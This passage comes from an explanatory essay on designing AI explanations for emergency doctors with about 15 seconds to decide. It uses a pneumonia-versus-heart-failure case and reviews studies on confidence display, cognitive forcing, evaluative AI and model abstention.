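A hospital can't make an alert reliable by adopting the same rule. If it had ordered staff to treat every patient flagged by the first Epic model, they would have treated about seven people without sepsis for each one who had it. An emergency doctor can also examine the patient and order another test, whereas a pilot at night has little information besides TCAS. Requiring the doctor to accept a model's diagnosis of pneumonia would lose the benefit of those extra checks. The hospital could still decide in advance who must respond to an alert and how soon, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

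## What must an explanation supply when time is short?

At 240 words a minute, a doctor with 15 seconds could read 60 words, but would then have no time left to look at the patient. An explanation of "pneumonia" for that doctor needs to include:

- a finding that separates pneumonia from heart failure
- something the doctor can look at to confirm it
- how often the model is wrong about patients like this one
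- which mistake would do more harm, and whether the doctor could undo it

The explanation must also be short enough to leave time for checking. Some of these requirements have much better evidence than others.

### A finding that separates the two diagnoses

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, build explanations from a statistical measure called weight of evidence. For a finding x and a diagnosis h, it is

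log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

Suppose 60% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 18% of those with heart failure. Fever is then 3.3 times as common with pneumonia, and the natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.2, the same as fever's contribution in the linear model. All these patients are breathless, so the ratio for breathlessness is 1, its weight is zero, and software can leave it out.

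Le and colleagues add up the weights of all the findings, which assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Swollen legs and a raised heart-strain marker may both depend on how severe the heart failure is, so adding their weights could count the same evidence twice. The formula also lets a person discount a finding. For example, the emergency doctor could set the weight of the portable X-ray machine's mark to zero.

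The doctor needs to see both the finding with the largest weight, which is the woman's fever, and the strongest finding against the prediction, which is her swollen legs. The fever isn't enough by itself because it may have another cause.

### Something to look at

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a simple pointer, a box around the suspicious part of a chest X-ray. They analysed the decisions of five radiologists, who read the same 90 images in four sessions and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. The researchers made up the AI results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

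| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 51% |
| AI without a box | 33% | 86% |
| AI with a box | 21% | 81% |

The boxes prevented only a small share of the errors that the AI's wrong results caused. Unexpectedly, radiologists' errors fell significantly on the cancers the AI had missed, where they saw no box because boxes appeared only when the AI labelled an image "abnormal". On the false alarms, where they did see a box, the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the "normal" images. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last. The finding on missed cancers also rests on only 20 readings per session, from five radiologists reading four cancers each.

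*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a clearer benefit when people answered questions with an AI's help. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

### How often is the model wrong about patients like her?

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, overriding it helps overall only if the share of its errors that the doctor catches is more than nine times the share of its right answers that the doctor overrides. If the display shows that the AI is wrong in 30% of cases like this one, the required ratio falls to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

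This can make the same doctor much more useful. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. It errs on 60 of the 200 patients of a difficult type (30%) and on 40 of the other 800 (5%). In the cases the doctor checks, he or she catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overrides 10% of the right answers.

| Patients the doctor checks | AI errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Final decisions right |
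|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Only the 200 difficult ones | 36 | 14 | 922 |

Without a reliability sign, this doctor does best by accepting all of the AI's predictions. Adding the sign lets the doctor outperform the AI while making only a fifth as many checks.

The example assumes that the doctor checks both groups equally well, but patients who are difficult for the AI may be difficult for the doctor too. If the doctor caught only 40% of the errors among the 200 and wrongly overrode 20% of the right answers, the doctor would correct 24 errors and introduce 28. The hospital therefore needs to measure how well its doctors do on these patients, not only how often the model fails.

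### Can people use a confidence score?

The usual sign of a prediction's reliability is the model's own confidence, which people may have to learn to interpret. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly said which colour had the most dots in a short animation. Every colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Each person made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

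| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 | Correct judgements, last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when likely to be wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They had much more trouble when its confidence was reversed, so that it was more confident when it was wrong, and 44% of the people who saw this failed to learn the pattern. An emergency doctor would probably learn more slowly than these participants, because the true diagnosis may take days to emerge. The experiment's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

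Earlier experiments on showing the AI's confidence had mixed results, according to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), partly because the method depends on people interpreting the numbers correctly. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a method that adjusts calibrated probabilities for the way people tend to misjudge them, which improved people's decisions.

Knowing an AI's average accuracy may not help people much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 50% of the time after seeing its answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen.

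A single score can also hide the reason for the uncertainty. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* distinguishes cases that are truly ambiguous from cases where the model has learned too little to predict reliably, and recommends a different response to each. If the model has learned from thousands of patients with the woman's four findings, and 31% of them had heart failure, the doctor has to manage that risk. If she comes from a nursing home unlike any in the training data, the 31% may be wrong, and the doctor needs another test or a specialist. In that case, the display should show a warning instead of the percentage.

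Without a warning, people may not notice that a case is unlike the AI's training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment in which people relied on an AI more in such cases, although it performed worse on them. But *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty and may ignore it.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can save time. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on scans. When the AI's uncertainty was displayed, they took an average of 39 seconds instead of 45 and trusted the AI more. Faster reviews and greater trust are improvements only if the physicians still noticed the AI's mistakes.

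### Which mistake would be worse?

A probability doesn't settle what to do until the doctor knows what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of heart failure, M the harm from leaving it untreated, and U the harm from giving heart-failure drugs to someone who doesn't need them. Giving the drugs is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × U.

If M is four times U, the doctor should treat for heart failure whenever p is above 20%. The linear model puts the woman's probability of heart failure at 31%, so the doctor should treat her for both heart failure and pneumonia, as long as the two treatments don't interfere with each other. This holds even though the model is right that pneumonia is more likely.

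One kind of error may well do more harm than another. For example, undertreating patients with acute respiratory failure may be more harmful than overtreating them, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

A doctor also needs more certainty when a decision is harder to reverse. She can give one dose of a drug, examine the woman again and stop if it isn't helping, but sending the woman home is harder to reverse.

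There is only indirect evidence that showing these costs would improve decisions. Higher stakes made people check mazes more carefully, but didn't make them more accurate on hotel reviews, where they had little to check.

### Three explanations for the same patient

Suppose the hospital's software can explain "pneumonia" in three ways. The first is a ranked list of what each finding added to the pneumonia score:

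- Breathlessness +1.5
- Shadow on one side +1.1
- Fever +1.0
- Raised heart-strain marker +0.3
- Swollen legs +0.1

The second is a paragraph by a language model:

> The findings are most consistent with pneumonia. The patient is in her seventies and has sudden breathlessness, which is common in lung infection at this age. Her high temperature points to an active infection, and the X-ray shows a shadow in the left lung that fits this diagnosis. She also has swollen legs and a raised heart-strain marker, but both are common in older people and can occur with severe infections, so heart failure is possible but less likely. Early antibiotics are appropriate, and the team should monitor her oxygen levels closely.

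The third is a display for a doctor with 15 seconds:

- Pneumonia likelier, but wrong in 3 of 10 similar patients
- Pneumonia: fever 38.7 °C; shadow on left only (boxed)
- Heart failure: swollen legs; raised heart-strain marker
- Not entered: recent changes to tablets
- Worse to miss: heart failure
- Review after first dose

| | Ranked list | Paragraph | Short display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 10 seconds |
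| Can the doctor confirm the findings? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the box shows where to look |
| Can the doctor see what favours heart failure? | No, everything appears to support pneumonia | Yes, but the text explains it away | Yes |
| Can the doctor see what the model didn't know? | No | No | Yes, and can ask her about it |
| Can the doctor see how often the model is wrong? | No | No | Yes, but can't check the figure at the bedside |

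The list is the quickest to read, but confirming that she is breathless and has swollen legs doesn't help the doctor choose between the diagnoses. The paragraph includes every relevant finding, but its reasons for dismissing the swollen legs and the marker are general claims that the doctor can't check in time. The short display leaves the doctor about five seconds to look at her legs or ask whether she has stopped taking her heart tablets.

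The doctor still has to trust that the software hasn't left out a more important finding and that the hospital measured the error rate properly. The doctor could also read the explanation and accept the answer without checking anything. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced the time people needed and often improved their accuracy, but did not make them less likely to follow wrong advice.

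### Making people think first

Even when people can check an explanation at a glance, they often don't. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, or making people think before they see or accept advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In those cases, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so people could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

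Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though in those cases they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Another group saw the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, and did no better than people who saw only the advice and explanation.

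People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the designs they preferred and trusted more, so a hospital that chose its software based on doctors' preferences might choose badly. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

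A doctor with 15 seconds cannot wait 30 seconds. But a doctor who has already examined the patient would need only a moment to choose "pneumonia" or "heart failure" before the AI's answer appears. Choosing took longer in the alien puzzles because people first had to solve each puzzle themselves.

The software could require a first answer only when it would help most. It could adapt to the person, since people who habitually overrelied on the AI in the alien puzzles seemed to benefit most from answering first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies the related idea of adjusting the AI's help to how much the user trusts it. Adapting to the case is probably easier in an emergency department. The hospital can measure the model's error rate for each type of patient, but may not have enough past decisions from one doctor to know whether that doctor overrelies.

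The software could also give its recommendation later. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) studied how AI could help pilots divert a flight to another airport. Zhang suggests that the AI should support the steps leading up to the decision and recommend an airport only towards the end. This approach suits a decision that takes several minutes better than one that takes 15 seconds.

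### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller goes further and argues that software need not recommend anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people rule out unlikely options and shows them evidence for and against any option they want to examine. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests using formal models of argument so that people can contest the evidence and several AI models can deliberate over it.

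Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong on half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, but no recommendation | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 76% | 53% |

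Evidence for all three prices made people much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the two columns grew from about 8 points to about 22, and people took no longer. They still departed from only 47% of its wrong answers and from 24% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.9, which is too low to improve on even an AI that errs 30% of the time. Misleading evidence also still fooled them. For one house, the evidence favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price.

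In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate how likely it was that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, those who saw the AI's estimate, and those who saw evidence for and against. People who saw only the estimate took about 41 seconds per case, while the groups with evidence took 52 to 57 seconds. Among those who had to click to see the evidence, 63% opened it every time.

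The results may differ partly because Kornowicz's AI was not significantly better than the participants, so they had little to gain from it. Also, when Kornowicz's participants with AI help had to ask for the evidence, they could ignore most of it, which Le's participants could not. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. An extra 10 to 16 seconds would use up most or all of the emergency doctor's time. The short display keeps the recommendation and adds the strongest evidence against it, which is a reasonable compromise.

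### When nobody can check the answer in time

Sometimes the doctor can't confirm anything useful in 15 seconds. The model may have combined hundreds of faint features of a scan, or the blood test that would settle the question may take an hour. The hospital then has to rely on what it decided beforehand.

A model could abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues, some of whom also ran the trial with 457 clinicians, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the predictions that the system was meant to withhold, nearly all of which were wrong.

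| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining stopped the wrong predictions from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI. All of them had confirmed beforehand that an abstention didn't mean the patient was healthy. The researchers suggest that some clinicians still took it to mean that, or that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed less affected, but they also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

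This was a favourable test, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide when the AI should abstain. In clinical use, a model would have to identify its own likely errors. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites earlier work in which medical language models often answered even when they had the option to abstain. It also distinguishes between two alternatives to answering: asking for more facts about the patient and handing the case to a clinician. A question such as "Has she stopped any tablets?" would help the emergency doctor more than a notice that the model is deferring.

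Whether abstaining pays depends on how well the doctor does alone. If the AI decides for the 200 difficult patients in the earlier example, it gets 140 right. Doctors with the 73% baseline accuracy of the 457 clinicians would get 146 right. But if the message about abstaining lowered their accuracy by seven points, as in Jabbour's results, they would get only 132. (That seven-point drop was not statistically significant.)

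| What the hospital can do | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model beforehand | Results for recent patients at the same hospital | Gives an error rate, but doesn't identify the errors |
| Fix limits on its use | Knowing which patients it handles badly | Unknown failures can remain within the limits |
| Have the model abstain | A good sign of when it is likely to be wrong | Doctors may take silence to mean no disease |
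| Let the model act alone | Fewer or less harmful errors than the doctor makes | Nobody catches the errors that remain |
| Leave the decision to the doctor | A doctor who is more accurate on these patients | Loses the AI's right answers |

A hospital could combine these by testing the model, excluding the types of patient it handles badly, and letting doctors accept its answers for the rest. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* explores this approach for moderating online content, where people identify in advance the cases they can trust the AI to decide. Letting a model act alone requires much stronger evidence. Aircraft collision avoidance systems come close to acting alone, since pilots must normally follow their instructions, but they had years of testing on a narrow task.

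Having a hospital test an AI is different from asking each doctor to look for its faults. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment with 234 participants in which people debugged an AI before working with it. They then relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. But their reliance didn't become more appropriate, and finding examples of errors didn't show them which later answers to reject.

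### Should expert verification replace explanations?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes to users after the fact. They want experts to certify AI systems instead, using standard tests, review panels and records of how accurate the predictions were. Their example is paracetamol, which has a proven record even though how it works isn't fully understood, as was true of aspirin for most of its history. Their argument doesn't apply to models that people can read, and they still want developers to study how black boxes work.

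They also present a dilemma. One half is close to Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. The other half is that if a simpler model explains the black box imperfectly, someone has to explain how the two differ, which requires a third model, and so on. They answer the suggestion that experts could check the explanations by arguing that an expert's approval wouldn't make an unfaithful explanation true.

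An explanation can be useful without being complete, contrary to what the dilemma assumes. The explanation "Without the fever, the model would have predicted heart failure" leaves out almost everything about the model, but a person can confirm it by rerunning the model without the fever, with no need for a third model. The dilemma also doesn't apply to evidence about the patient, such as the woman's swollen legs.

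The trial of 457 clinicians shows that explanations failed to protect them from a biased AI, but not that explanations made things worse, because the AI misled them at least as much without explanations. Afroogh and colleagues cite the trial as part of a case that explanations can impair judgement, which is a stronger conclusion than the trial supports.

If experts have to verify each answer before anyone relies on it, the expert in an emergency department is the doctor, who has only 15 seconds. If experts instead certify the model in advance, the doctor knows that it is right about 90% of patients, but not whether it is right about this woman. The certification may also become inaccurate when the hospital's equipment or patients change. Advance testing is still the only reliable source for the short display's line "wrong in 3 of 10 similar patients", because a doctor can't measure an error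 rate at the bedside.
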